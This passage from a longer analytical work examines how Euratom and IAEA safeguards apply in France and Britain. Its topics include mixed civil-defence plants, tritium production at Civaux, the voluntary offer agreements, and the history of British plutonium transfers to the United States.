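### A civil campaign followed by a defence campaign

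Suppose that a French plant turns plutonium solution into oxide powder, alternating between civil material and material that France might assign to defence. France and the Commission have agreed that inspectors will stay out of the process area during defence work. The plant and all the figures are invented.

| Stage | What inspectors see | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Before opening | The declared design, which they compare with the building | Little, if they can enter every room |
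| Civil campaign | 400 kg of plutonium arriving and 396 kg leaving as oxide, with accounts, samples and camera recordings | Little beyond the accuracy of instruments that they can test |
| Changeover | 3 kg of scrap in a sealed store, and an estimated 0.8 kg stuck in pipes and filters, where the books show 1 kg | That the estimate is fair, since nobody can weigh powder inside a pipe |
| Defence campaign | The seal on the scrap store | The amount, origin and destination of the defence material, and that nobody alters the plant |
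| Return to civil work | The seal, the layout and a new estimate of 0.5 kg in the pipes | The operator's explanation for the 0.3 kg difference |

The regulation does not expressly require an inventory at the changeover, but the Commission can require one in its decision for the plant. Without an inventory, inspectors would struggle to separate the results of the civil campaign from whatever happened afterwards.

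The 0.3 kg may have left with the defence product, or one of the two estimates may be wrong. Even if the second estimate had also been 0.8 kg, the pipes might not hold the same plutonium, because a new batch can flush out an old one and leave its own residue. Measuring the mix of isotopes would help, since plutonium made for weapons usually contains more plutonium-239 than plutonium from power stations. France might object that the measurement would reveal something about its weapons material.

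A few hundred grams is small compared with the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg, although losses could add up over many campaigns. The larger worry is that someone could bring civil plutonium from another plant into the defence campaign. Inspectors at this plant would not see it, but the other plant's stock would fall and its operator would have to account for the loss. Safeguards on an alternating plant therefore depend heavily on accurate accounts everywhere else.

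A shared plant is harder to check. If civil and defence solutions pass through the same tank, the operator can close a material balance for the whole tank, but France may keep the defence quantities secret. Inspectors would then have to work out the civil share from figures they cannot fully verify. Separate lines would avoid this problem but would require duplicate equipment.

France has little reason to divert its own plutonium secretly, since it can assign civil material to defence openly. It would have more reason to divert material that it has promised a foreign supplier to use only for peaceful purposes.

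### The Comité technique Euratom

The Comité technique Euratom authorises transfers between activities under Euratom safeguards and activities outside them as part of managing the nuclear material that defence needs, according to *Non-prolifération nucléaire* (2015), by France's institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety (IRSN). A French operator therefore needs the Comité's authorisation to send civil plutonium to the weapons programme or bring defence material back into civil use.

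*Décret no 2011-607 du 30 mai 2011 relatif au comité technique Euratom* (Journal officiel, 2011) places the Comité under the prime minister. Its members are experts from the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the state atomic energy commission, which also provides its secretariat. The decree makes the Comité responsible for following inspections by the European Commission and the IAEA and for dealing with both bodies. It does not mention the power to authorise transfers that IRSN describes.

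The CEA also develops France's nuclear warheads, so the Comité's members belong to the organisation that receives much of the material it releases. This has a practical advantage, because few other French bodies would know both the civil and military stocks well enough to keep the two accounts consistent. But the Comité is not an independent check on the movement of material into defence, even though the prime minister has authority over it. The Commission can verify that the civil accounts record a transfer, but Article 39 does not let it veto the decision to assign the material.

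French officials also influence what inspectors see. IRSN, since merged into a new nuclear safety authority, supplied many of the escorts, mostly for annual inventory checks. The escorts helped inspectors finish their work and advised operators on how to answer questions. They also protected commercial and defence secrets and made sure that inspectors did not exceed their mandate. IRSN admitted that advising the companies under inspection was an unusual role for an institute that normally supported the authorities.

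Some restrictions on inspectors' access serve the purpose of safeguards. At the Georges Besse II enrichment plant, near Pierrelatte, a close look at the centrifuges could help other countries copy them. An escort could suggest another way for an inspector to get the same assurance without seeing the sensitive part. This works if the alternative does provide that assurance. In a mixed installation, the state has an interest in what the inspector concludes, and the inspector has to judge whether the alternative is good enough.

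### Foreign material under peaceful-use promises

Suppliers often sell uranium only on the promise that it will be used peacefully. Euratom makes some of these promises in cooperation agreements with countries outside the Community, and France makes others itself, including in agreements with Australia and Japan. Under its regulation, the European Commission gives each relevant Euratom obligation a code. Operators must record the code for the material in their accounts, inventories, reports, and notices of imports and exports. If material needs a supplier's consent to go abroad, the operator must wait for the Commission to confirm that consent before sending it.

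Operators may mix material from different sources unless an agreement forbids it. If an operator blends 60 kg of uranium under an Australian code with 40 kg that carries no code, 60% of the product carries the Australian obligation. The same proportion applies to by-products, waste and processing losses. Operators that handle material from many suppliers can ask to report it under a single pool code, but they must still know the total for each obligation and report it to the Commission every month.

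With the Commission's approval, operators can also exchange obligations between two quantities of material. Suppose one French store holds ten tonnes of Australian natural uranium and another holds ten tonnes in the same form with no obligation. If the exchange meets the conditions of the relevant agreement, the obligation code moves from the Australian uranium to the other ten tonnes. The accounts still show ten tonnes reserved for peaceful use, but not the ten that Australia supplied.

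In principle, France could then assign the Australian uranium to defence. Whether that would be lawful would depend on the agreement's terms and the conditions the Commission set for the exchange. This system suits an industry that mixes and processes uranium from many countries and cannot trace individual atoms. A supplier that wanted its own uranium kept physically away from weapons work would need stricter terms.

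Bonino and Oddou describe a three-layer system for verifying France's commitments under supply agreements, which uses both Euratom's and France's accounts. The Comité monitors these commitments and also authorises transfers to defence, so the same body that approves the transfers helps to ensure that they include no foreign material. This makes the Commission's separate accounts especially valuable, because a coded quantity that vanished from a civil plant would leave a gap in records that France does not control alone.

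### How French inspections compare with those elsewhere

In 2017 the Commission carried out 326 inspections in France, which took about 1,399 person-days (a person-day is one inspector at one site for one day), according to Bonino and Oddou. This was about 37% of the inspection effort in the European Union, which implies a total of roughly 3,800 person-days. Including IAEA inspections, the totals for France were 345 inspections and 1,521 person-days, and the Commission accounted for more than 90% of each.

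IRSN counted more than 2,700 person-days of inspection in 2002 and 1,389 in 2010, a fall of about half that it attributed to financial reasons. The level then stayed roughly steady. The Commission made more use of surveillance equipment and short-notice inspections, and in 2005 its inspectors also began to audit operators' quality systems. The chance of detecting a loss therefore need not have fallen as much as the number of person-days, although inspectors have less time to examine things themselves.

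Bonino and Oddou call France the most heavily controlled nuclear-weapon state in the world. That is plausible, because France and Britain were the only nuclear-weapon states with Euratom inspectors in 2017. The 37% share mostly reflects the size of the French nuclear industry and does not show how much time inspectors spent in mixed installations.

The two officials also claim that Euratom's controls in France are identical to those in member states without nuclear weapons. This is nearly right for a civil power station. The same inspectors check the same kinds of accounts under the same treaty powers, apart from the three duties that never apply in France. French operators must also notify the Commission before sending more than one effective kilogram to a non-nuclear-weapon member state, whereas a shipment between Germany and Spain, for example, needs no such notice.

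The claim does not hold for mixed installations. Unlike a French operator, a German operator cannot omit parts of a plant's design from its declaration on the grounds that the plant also handles weapons material, or show inspectors other records in place of shipping documents under Article 39. The inequality that Germany accepted in 1957 also remains, because inspectors can ask whether Germany has declared all its nuclear material, while in France they check only the civil side.

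### Tritium from the Civaux reactors

On 18 March 2024 the armed forces minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that EDF, the French electricity company, would help supply tritium for nuclear weapons. The Ministère des Armées explained in *Déplacement du ministre des Armées à la centrale EDF de Civaux* (2024) that both reactors at the Civaux power station in western France would irradiate material containing lithium while producing electricity as usual. The CEA would then take the material to one of its own sites to produce the tritium.

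Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, makes nuclear warheads more powerful. A lithium-6 nucleus splits into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron. About half of any tritium stock decays in twelve years, so France has to keep replacing it even if it builds no more warheads. The CEA had made tritium in its own reactors, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *France to produce tritium for nuclear weapons in EDF civilian nuclear reactors* (2024) notes, while the United States already used Tennessee Valley Authority power reactors. Etienne Dutheil, EDF's head of nuclear production, said in Bloomberg's *EDF to Produce Radioactive Material for France's Nuclear Weapons* (2024) that the government wanted a second source. Lecornu described the partnership as a long-term strategy under consideration since the 1990s, according to The Brussels Times' *Nuclear deterrence*.

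Tritium is not nuclear material under the Euratom treaty, whose definition covers uranium, plutonium and thorium, including their ores. IRSN points out that French rules also treat tritium, lithium-6 and deuterium (another form of hydrogen) as nuclear material, so France controls tritium under its own law but does not have to report it to Euratom. The Council of Ministers can add other fissile materials to the treaty's list, but tritium is not fissile, so bringing it under safeguards would probably require amending the treaty.

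EDF (2024) maintains that Civaux will remain under the rules for civil nuclear installations and will not host military production. On this view, Article 39 does not affect the reactors. EDF's uranium stays in the civil accounts, the spent fuel is still open to inspection, and only lithium and tritium leave for the weapons programme. Reactor operators do, however, complete a questionnaire for the Commission that covers the purpose of the plant and any experimental assemblies in the core. Inspectors could therefore learn about the lithium without having to account for the tritium.

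A reasonable objection to this separation is that civil fuel would help make weapons, because the neutrons that make the tritium come from uranium in the civil accounts. Under a strict reading of Article 77, the irradiation might count as diversion if EDF declared only electricity production. EDF could avoid this by declaring both purposes.

Energy workers and scientists critical of the nuclear industry have objected to the plan on broader grounds. In *Faire l'électricité, pas la guerre* (2024), the union FNME-CGT linked the plan to what it called the French president's "war propaganda" and quoted EDF's nuclear production director, who described the irradiation as a minor activity for national defence about which he could say no more. In *Gazette nucléaire n° 305 et 306* (2025), the scientists' group GSIEN cited Civaux as evidence of the historical link between civil and military nuclear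 power. Article 39 does not settle this disagreement because it classifies plants and nuclear material, whereas France proposes to use a civil plant to make a military product that does not count as nuclear material.

Foreign uranium may cause the most difficulty. The International Panel on Fissile Materials notes that American policy requires tritium-producing reactors to use uranium free of peaceful-use obligations. If France followed the same rule, EDF would have to run Civaux on such uranium or arrange an exchange of codes. If it did not, a supplier might argue that making tritium with its uranium broke the peaceful-use obligation, even though no uranium left the reactor for a weapon. The outcome would depend on the wording of the supply agreement.

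The International Panel on Fissile Materials expected the regulator to approve the irradiation in September 2024 and the first test assemblies to be in the reactor in 2025. But EDF planned to submit a file in September 2024, so approval that month is unlikely. EDF (2026) still lists Civaux as a civil nuclear installation in its annual report on the site. As of October 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the regulator has approved the irradiation or EDF has loaded any lithium.

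## The agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require France or Britain to admit IAEA inspectors, but in the 1970s both signed voluntary offer agreements, which let the agency inspect civil material. The idea came from the treaty negotiations of 1965 to 1968, when governments that were about to give up nuclear weapons asked why inspectors should visit only their industries.

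### The American and British offers of 1967

Goldschmidt, who chaired the IAEA's Board of Governors when he wrote *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, says the inspection clause was one of the hardest for the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept. Countries had usually accepted restrictions on their nuclear work in return for help with it. Under the treaty, they would give up nuclear weapons for good and open all their peaceful nuclear activities to permanent inspection, while the nuclear-weapon states promised only to negotiate about disarmament.

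West Germany, Italy and Japan wanted the same freedom in civil nuclear power as the countries they would compete with. They feared that American and British companies would both profit from military research and escape inspection. Germany and Japan also argued that inspection could lead to industrial espionage. An inspector who had seen inside a new enrichment plant, for instance, might pass its design to a rival. Germany had already objected to unequal inspection in the Euratom talks of 1956–57.

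In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson and the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, promised to open their countries' peaceful nuclear plants to the IAEA, so that American and British companies would run the same risk of espionage as companies elsewhere. The Soviet Union refused to do the same under any circumstances. However, Sudakovova (2019) notes in *BREXATOM* that all the nuclear-weapon states have since concluded such agreements, beginning with Britain.

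According to the preamble to the British agreement, which the IAEA's *Accord en date du 6 septembre 1976 entre le Royaume-Uni de Grande-Bretagne* (1978) reproduces in French, Britain offered to accept safeguards to encourage countries to join the treaty, by showing them that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. John Moore, an energy minister, gave parliament the same reason (Hansard, 1983). The preamble does not present the offer as a restraint on British weapons.

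### Euratom's claim to equal status

The Commission already inspected Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon members, and they also wanted the treaty to accept those inspections as sufficient, so that the IAEA would not have to inspect them at all. The United States had accepted Euratom's safeguards for its own exports, which encouraged them.

The Soviet Union would not agree. Goldschmidt writes that its main aim in the negotiations was to have the IAEA verify that Germany had no nuclear weapons, and it thought Euratom would to some extent let the Germans inspect themselves. As a modest concession to the Euratom members, the IAEA would treat Euratom's safeguards like a national accounting system and check the results instead of starting from nothing.

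Belgium, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands made their ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty conditional on a satisfactory agreement between Euratom and the IAEA. The two organisations signed the agreement on 5 April 1973, the five states ratified the treaty in May 1975, and the agreement took effect in 1977. It became the model for the British and French agreements. Under all three, the Commission supplies the nuclear material accounts and the IAEA checks them, partly by taking its own measurements.

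France refused to take its seat in the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not join the treaty until 1992. According to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1977)519* (1977), the French government agreed in principle in July 1977 to negotiate with the IAEA, provided that the text took account of its special situation as a military nuclear power. Britain had already signed its agreement by then, and the preamble to the French agreement refers to it.

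### Who decides what the IAEA can inspect

Britain, Euratom and the IAEA signed their agreement (information circular INFCIRC/263) on 6 September 1976, and it took effect on 14 August 1978. The French agreement, INFCIRC/290, dates from 27 July 1978 and took effect on 12 September 1981. Most articles in the two agreements match, but the IAEA's *Accord entre la France, la Communauté Européenne de l'Energie Atomique et l'Agence* (1981) gives France more freedom on three points.

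| | British agreement | French agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered (Article 1) | Nuclear material in facilities in Britain, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only" | Nuclear material that France designates |
| Who draws up the list of facilities (Article 1) | Britain | France |
| Taking a facility off the list (Article 1) | At any time for national security reasons, with advance notice | At any time, with advance notice but no reason |
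| Withdrawing material (Articles 1 and 14) | For national security reasons, with advance notice | With advance notice but no reason |
| Who chooses the facilities for routine inspection (Articles 2 and 78) | The IAEA, from the British list | The IAEA, from the French list |

Britain had to include everything civil on its list unless it could justify an exclusion. The UK government therefore described the list as one of the country's civil nuclear facilities, any of which the IAEA could designate for inspection. France chooses what to include on the list it gives the IAEA, and can leave off a power station that is under Euratom safeguards without explaining why.

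The IAEA then picks facilities from the list. It still receives the accounts and design information for the facilities it does not pick, but it does not routinely inspect them. The state cannot veto the choice, but it can ask for consultations if it thinks the IAEA is concentrating too heavily on certain plants. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements" supplementing the Agreement* (1979), which explains how the British agreement was to work in practice, calls both the state's list and the IAEA's selection unilateral acts, meaning that neither side needed the other's approval.

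France can choose which material to designate, but Article 23 of its agreement sets a minimum. Before 1981 the IAEA could already apply safeguards in France under separate agreements, for example when a supplier had asked for them. Article 23 suspends those safeguards while the French agreement is in force. In exchange, the material under the French agreement must always be at least equal in quantity and composition to what the separate agreements would have covered. If they would have covered two tonnes of plutonium, France could offer a different two tonnes of similar composition, but not one tonne of plutonium or two tonnes of natural uranium.

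### How material leaves

Neither state needs permission to withdraw material. A state tells the Commission and the IAEA beforehand, and the material leaves the accounts under the agreement. If the material later becomes available again, the state reports that too. British governments used the right to withdraw material many times.

The British condition about national security was probably weaker than it looks. Goldschmidt remarks that the states offering inspection remained the sole judges of what security required. Unresolved disputes about the agreement's interpretation go to five arbitrators, whose decision binds all parties, so the IAEA could in theory have argued that a particular withdrawal had nothing to do with security. To win, it would have needed to know what Britain intended to do with the material, and Britain could have refused to say. The condition did make each withdrawal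 a kind of public admission, because notifying one implied a defence purpose. A French notice does not imply this, because France can withdraw material from the IAEA agreement and leave it under Euratom safeguards in the same civil store.

Withdrawal is more complicated when an operator mixes safeguarded material with other material. Under the French agreement, the whole mixture is under safeguards for as long as it exists. When the operator separates it, the two parts share any losses in proportion to the amounts mixed. Suppose a plant blends 30 kg of safeguarded plutonium with 70 kg from outside the agreement and loses 2 kg in processing. The safeguarded share of the loss is 0.6 kg, so 29.4 kg must remain under safeguards and 68.6 kg may leave.

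Since notified withdrawals are lawful, IAEA inspectors look only for unnotified ones. Their technical conclusion is the amount of material unaccounted for, with its margin of error, in each material balance area at the facilities the agency has chosen, rather than a judgement on the country as a whole. If the inspectors cannot rule out an improper withdrawal, the Board of Governors can ask the state to correct the problem. If that fails, the Board can use the reporting procedure in the IAEA's statute, which leads to the UN Security Council, where France and Britain each have a veto.

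### How much inspection the agreements allow

Both agreements cap the IAEA's routine inspections. A reactor or sealed store can receive at most 50 person-days a year. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the cap depends on E, the plant's stock or its yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is larger:

maximum person-days a year = 30 × √E

The cap for such a plant is never below 450 person-days. For a reprocessing plant that separates 1,000 kg of plutonium a year, E is about 1,000, so the cap is 30 × 31.6, or about 950 person-days. A plant four times as large has a cap only twice as high, because the cap rises with the square root of E.

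The planning papers for Britain stayed within these limits but were still generous. They set out how many person-days a year Euratom and the IAEA would each spend at typical plants:

| Type of plant | Euratom | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plant for fast-reactor fuel, 1,000 kg of plutonium a year | 670 | 630 |
| Mixed-oxide fuel plant, 300 kg of plutonium a year | 530 | 500 |
| Fuel store for a fast reactor | 300 | 300 |
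| Gas-cooled power station | 50 | 48 |

The inspectors were to work in joint teams at enrichment and reprocessing plants, and wherever there was a significant amount of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A team would share working papers, use one seal where both organisations needed one, and give both organisations a full copy of the data so that each could reach its own conclusion. Any member could do a task that needed only one person. The European Commission stressed that similar plants in Britain and in the non-nuclear-weapon states would receive similar safeguards, as Wilson had promised. But this applied only to plants that the IAEA chose to inspect.

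The agreements protect the host state in other ways. The IAEA needs the consent of both the state and the Commission for each inspector it sends, whereas Euratom only has to consult the state. If France or Britain considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, it can make the IAEA study the design documents on the state's premises or the Commission's. Routine inspectors see the accounts and agreed points in the plant. The IAEA usually gives 24 hours' notice for plutonium and more highly enriched uranium and a week's notice otherwise, although it may make some visits unannounced.

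### The additional protocols

France and Britain signed additional protocols to their agreements on 22 September 1998, and both took effect on 30 April 2004. The protocols mostly require the two countries to provide information about their dealings with other countries. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, an additional protocol helps the IAEA find undeclared activities, and a hidden enrichment plant would be strong evidence that the state had broken the treaty. A search of France would prove little, because a hidden plant there might be a military one, which the treaty allows.

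The Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi autorisant la ratification du protocole additionnel à l'accord* (2002) sets out what France and the Commission report under the additional protocol. France describes its nuclear fuel research with non-nuclear-weapon states and its plans for such cooperation over the next ten years. Every three months, it lists exports of specified nuclear equipment to such states outside the Community, including where the buyer intends to use it. The Commission reports large shipments of uranium that is not yet pure enough for fuel, which ordinary accounting under the French agreement does not cover.

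If French companies send three four-tonne shipments to the same country in one year, each is below the ten-tonne threshold, but the total exceeds it, so the Commission has to report them. If the buyer's declarations account for only eight tonnes, the IAEA has a reason to ask about the other four, a gap it could not have found from the buyer's records alone.

The IAEA can also ask to collect environmental samples, such as dust or soil, at places it specifies in France. The stated aim is to help it detect clandestine nuclear activities in a non-nuclear-weapon state. The protocol does not explain how samples from France would help, but they would probably be used for comparison. For example, if inspectors find traces of enriched uranium on second-hand equipment in another country, a sample from the French plant that previously used the equipment could show whether the traces came from there.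 France may refuse access to a place, but it must then make every reasonable effort to meet the request nearby or by other means.

The British protocol, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2005), has the same main aim but allows the IAEA to do more inside the country. The IAEA can visit any place in a facility it has selected for inspection, sometimes at two hours' notice, and one permitted purpose is to make safeguards there more effective. It can also confirm that a formerly selected plant has closed. Britain had to report its ten-year plans for the whole civil fuel cycle, whereas France reports only plans that involve non-nuclear-weapon states. Neither protocol requires a general site description, and nor do Euratom's rules for France, so inspectors have no good way to find out what a state has left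 off its list.

### Is inspection in nuclear-weapon states only symbolic?

Goldschmidt thought that the offers of 1967 were mainly psychological. He compared a nuclear-weapon state to a traveller who may choose which of his suitcases customs officials examine. He also doubted that the IAEA would spend much money or manpower on inspections of no practical value.

The comparison suits the French agreement better than the British one. Britain had to present all its civil material to the IAEA and could withhold some only by claiming that it concerned national security. In both countries, Euratom's inspectors were already checking the civil material, including what the IAEA did not select. But Goldschmidt was right that the state controls what the IAEA sees.

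His prediction about manpower was also fairly accurate for France. The 2017 totals that Bonino and Oddou give for France imply that the IAEA carried out about 19 inspections there and spent about 122 person-days on them, roughly a quarter of what the 1979 plans had allotted to the IAEA at a single British mixed-oxide fuel plant. These figures are nine years old. The IAEA's list of French agreements, updated in March 2026, shows that the legal basis is unchanged, but it does not give the number of inspections.

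Inspections can be useful even when there are few of them. In 1992, Euratom and the IAEA agreed to share more work and avoid duplication. Sudakovova reports that this greatly reduced inspection effort across the Community. The safeguards agreements also require the IAEA to concentrate on material that a state could easily turn into weapons. Before Britain left Euratom, the IAEA inspected the stores of separated plutonium at Sellafield and the centrifuge enrichment plant at Capenhurst. A few visits to places like these are worth more than many visits to power stations. The preamble to France's agreement goes further and calls for the IAEA to spend no more than the agreement's limited purpose requires. This is reasonable because while inspectors are in France, they are not available to inspect countries where diversion would break the treaty.

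Defenders of the offers can point first to the original argument, that they equalised burdens. This has some force, but less for France and Britain than for the United States, because French and British operators already kept accounts for Euratom and admitted its inspectors. They therefore bore most of the ordinary burden of safeguards without the IAEA. The offers added the risk from inspectors who came from outside the Community, but the IAEA's small presence kept that risk low. British companies received fewer IAEA visits than their German competitors.

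The timing suggests that the promise mattered more than the inspections. The five Euratom states ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 1975, more than a year before Britain signed its agreement and three years before it took effect. It is hard to tell how much the promise contributed. The five had made ratification conditional on the agreement between Euratom and the IAEA, and Goldschmidt considers the treaty's guarantee of free civil nuclear development a central point for Germany, Italy and Japan. The offers probably made the treaty easier to defend at home, but there is no good evidence that any of these states would have stayed out without the offers.

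Another argument is that inspectors can use plants in nuclear-weapon states to train and to test equipment. This is more persuasive for large reprocessing plants, because losses are hardest to detect there and few other countries have such plants. An inspector who has learned to follow plutonium through a French plant can use the same skills in Japan. The benefit does not depend on any suspicion of France. However, the IAEA could get much of this benefit through a training agreement, without presenting the visits as verification.

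The offers might also provide experience for a treaty banning the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, which governments have discussed for decades. Such a treaty would require inspectors at enrichment and reprocessing plants in the nuclear-weapon states. They would already have accounts, design information and places for their cameras at the listed civil plants. The right to withdraw material would need to change so that states could not move newly produced plutonium into weapons. Plants that had worked for the military, such as Marcoule and Pierrelatte, would be the hardest to inspect. The IAEA gains least experience at these plants from a voluntary offer, because the state can leave them off the list.

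## Britain: dual-purpose reactors and withdrawals from safeguards

Euratom inspection probably mattered little in Britain's decision to join the European Communities in 1973. The government's main aim was the common market, and inspection came with membership. Foreign inspection was also less novel than in 1957, since Harold Wilson had already promised to open civil plants to the IAEA.

By 1973, Britain had been making plutonium for weapons for more than twenty years, partly in plants that also served civil nuclear power. From 1954 a single body, the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, ran the reactors, the reprocessing plant and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston in southern England. The Ministry of Defence admits in its official plutonium history, *Plutonium and Aldermaston* (2000), that nobody thought mixing the civil and military programmes was significant at the time. British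 Nuclear Fuels Ltd (BNFL) took over the Authority's production plants in 1971, and the Ministry took over Aldermaston in 1973.

These changes separated the organisations more cleanly than they separated the material. Aldermaston still made plutonium fuel for civil research reactors, and in the financial year 1973/74 it sent 256 kg of plutonium to Winfrith, a civil research site. To protect secrets and installations at Aldermaston, the government kept such plutonium outside Euratom safeguards while it was there. This is hard to reconcile with Article 84, whose defence exemption does not cover civil material on a secret site.

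### Calder Hall and Chapelcross

Calder Hall, on the Sellafield site in north-west England, started up in 1956, and Chapelcross in southern Scotland followed in 1958. Each had four reactors that could generate electricity for the national grid and make plutonium for warheads. All eight were Magnox reactors, the gas-cooled design that Britain also used for its first civil power stations.

Making weapons-grade plutonium and generating electricity differed mainly in how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. Plutonium-239 forms first, but the longer it stays, the more of it captures another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which weapon designers do not want. Britain calls plutonium weapons-grade if it contains no more than 8% plutonium-240, and reactor-grade above that. Operators therefore took the fuel out early to make weapons-grade plutonium, but left it in longer to make electricity cheaply.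 Both used the same reactor, so an inspector could not have told them apart by looking only at the building.

When the armed forces did not need plutonium, the operators ran the reactors for electricity. Even then both stations stayed outside safeguards as a defence reserve, and BNFL fuelled them with uranium from stocks also outside safeguards. Inspectors therefore had no civil periods to check, unlike at a mixed installation.

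In April 1995 the foreign secretary announced that Britain had stopped producing fissile material for explosives. Calder Hall and its fuel came under safeguards in 1996 (Hansard, 2000). Chapelcross was still making tritium for warheads, and a minister confirmed that by November 2000 it was the only Magnox station outside Euratom safeguards (Hansard, 2000). Both stations have since closed.

Britain made tritium at Chapelcross and kept the whole plant and its fuel outside the civil accounts. The French plan for Civaux would instead keep the uranium in those accounts. Britain's approach gave inspectors less to see, but it avoided the question of whether civil uranium was being used to help make a weapon.

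### One reprocessing plant for civil and military fuel

Sellafield used the same reprocessing plant for fuel from Calder Hall, Chapelcross and the civil power stations. At first it ran weapons-grade material in separate campaigns, because mixing in civil fuel would have raised the share of plutonium-240. It also processed civil and military fuel together, and BNFL then credited each customer with plutonium according to how much fuel that customer had sent that year.

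Suppose in one year the plant took 900 tonnes of civil fuel and 100 tonnes of military fuel, all with the same plutonium content, and separated 2,000 kg of plutonium. BNFL would credit 1,800 kg to its civil customers and 200 kg to the Ministry of Defence. Some of the Ministry's 200 kg would have come from civil fuel, and an equal amount of plutonium from military fuel would be in the civil store. The Ministry compares this to a bank, which keeps each customer's balance correct without tracking individual notes. The comparison is fair for quantities, but it would not reassure someone who objected to any plutonium from a power station reaching a warhead.

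The government also kept about 4.1 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium at Sellafield outside safeguards, although the Ministry never needed it for weapons and BNFL owned part of it. It did this to make it harder for outsiders to work out how much plutonium was available for warheads. They could have estimated the eight reactors' total plutonium production from the electricity records, then subtracted the reactor-grade plutonium if they knew how much there was.

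The Ministry gives this explanation openly in *Plutonium and Aldermaston*. For years, therefore, the defence exemption covered several tonnes of plutonium to protect the information their quantity would have revealed, rather than because of their intended use. Article 84 does not mention that ground for exemption.

### The plutonium sent to the United States

Britain also sent plutonium to the United States under the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement, which lets the two countries exchange nuclear material for military purposes. Between 1960 and 1979 it supplied about 5.4 tonnes in three exchanges, known as Barters A, B and C. In return it received 6.7 kg of tritium and 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for defence.

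| Exchange | Years | Plutonium | Reactors it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barter A | 1960–1969 | 0.5 tonnes | Calder Hall and Chapelcross |
| Barter B | 1964–1969 | 4.1 tonnes | Partly civil power stations |
| Barter C | 1975–1979 | 0.8 tonnes | Calder Hall and Chapelcross |

(The 4.1 tonnes in Barter B have nothing to do with the 4.1 tonnes that remained at Sellafield.)

The British government's defence relies on an American promise. In April 1964 the prime minister, Sir Alec Douglas-Home, told parliament that the United States would use plutonium from British civil reactors for civil purposes, as a minister recalled in Hansard (1989). The promise did not cover Barter C. Both the Ministry's history and *The Future of Britain's WMD*, an American account of the exchanges, acknowledge that some of that plutonium went into American weapons.

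The Ministry of Defence's summary of its own history, *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, blurs this point by reporting an American assurance that no British plutonium transferred since 1964 had gone into weapons. That cannot be right for Barter C. The narrower statement in the full history, about plutonium from civil reactors, is more reliable.

Even the narrower promise applied to an amount of plutonium rather than to particular atoms, as with the exchange of obligations between uranium stocks in France. According to *The Future of Britain's WMD*, the two governments agreed that the United States could substitute an equal amount of its own plutonium for British plutonium in its civil programmes. On its face, this let American officials put British civil plutonium to other uses as long as they used the same quantity of American plutonium for civil work.

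### Did plutonium from civil power stations reach weapons?

Critics often cite an American nuclear test in Nevada in 1962. The United States disclosed in 1977 that the test had used reactor-grade plutonium. Jones (2013) notes in *1962 Nuclear Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* that the plutonium came from Britain under the 1958 agreement. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, calls it "civilian grade" and reports in *BNF plutonium used in US tests* that BNFL confirmed it came from Calder Hall and Chapelcross.

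Reactor-grade plutonium does not necessarily come from a civil reactor. The two stations could produce it whenever they ran for electricity, but the government classed them as military. The test is evidence about whether such plutonium can explode, but it does not show that plutonium from a civil power station was used in a bomb. The first civil Magnox reactors started only in August 1961, and their fuel had to be irradiated, cooled and reprocessed before the plutonium could be shipped. The Ministry considers it extremely unlikely that any civil plutonium reached America before the promise of 1964, although it concedes that it cannot confirm this from the records.

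The physicist Keith Barnham and his colleagues tried to establish from outside government how much plutonium the civil reactors had made and where it had gone. They published a paper in *Nature* in 1985. A later paper, *British civil plutonium* (Barnham, Hart and Nelson, 1988), drew on ministers' answers in parliament and evidence to the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. A check of this kind compares how much plutonium the reactors should have produced, given the heat they generated, with how much the government declares.

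Ministers did not make such checks easy. In Hansard (1983) the government reported 17 tonnes of civil Magnox plutonium stored as oxide at BNFL and another 9 tonnes in fuel still in the reactors, each to the nearest half tonne. Each figure could be off by up to 250 kg from rounding alone, or about 30 significant quantities. In Hansard (1984) Margaret Thatcher refused to give the civil share of the plutonium sent to America, saying that disclosure might help someone calculate how much highly enriched uranium Britain had received for defence in return.

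The Ministry of Defence's history of 2000 put the plutonium that had reached Aldermaston by March 1999 at 16.83 tonnes and the plutonium that had left at 13.61 tonnes. That should have left 3.22 tonnes, but the Ministry had 3.51 tonnes, an excess of 0.29 tonnes. It blamed poor records from the 1950s and early 1960s. An excess is less alarming than a shortage, but it shows that the records were wrong by about 36 significant quantities. A loss of 100 kg could have gone unnoticed if the records had also missed 390 kg of deliveries.

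Barnham used this discrepancy, and BioEd Online's *Plutonium books don't balance* describes his further criticism that British audits leave out any plutonium in the metal cans that operators strip from spent fuel before reprocessing. His criticism of the accounts is sound, but a gap in them does not show where plutonium went.

The Ministry argued from the same figures that it had not taken civil plutonium for weapons, because Aldermaston had sent 2.4 tonnes more to civil research sites than it had received from them. But most of Aldermaston's plutonium came from Sellafield, and the published total for those deliveries combines plutonium for weapons, for the American exchanges and for civil research. Without the civil part of that total, nobody can tell whether Aldermaston passed on all the civil plutonium it received.

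On balance, there is no good evidence that Britain put plutonium from its civil power stations into its own warheads. But the critics are right that these stations helped the military programme, even if the Americans fully kept their promise. Britain traded civil plutonium to the United States for highly enriched uranium that it used for defence. Euratom could not have objected, because Britain sent all of that plutonium before 1971.

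### What Britain declared in 1998

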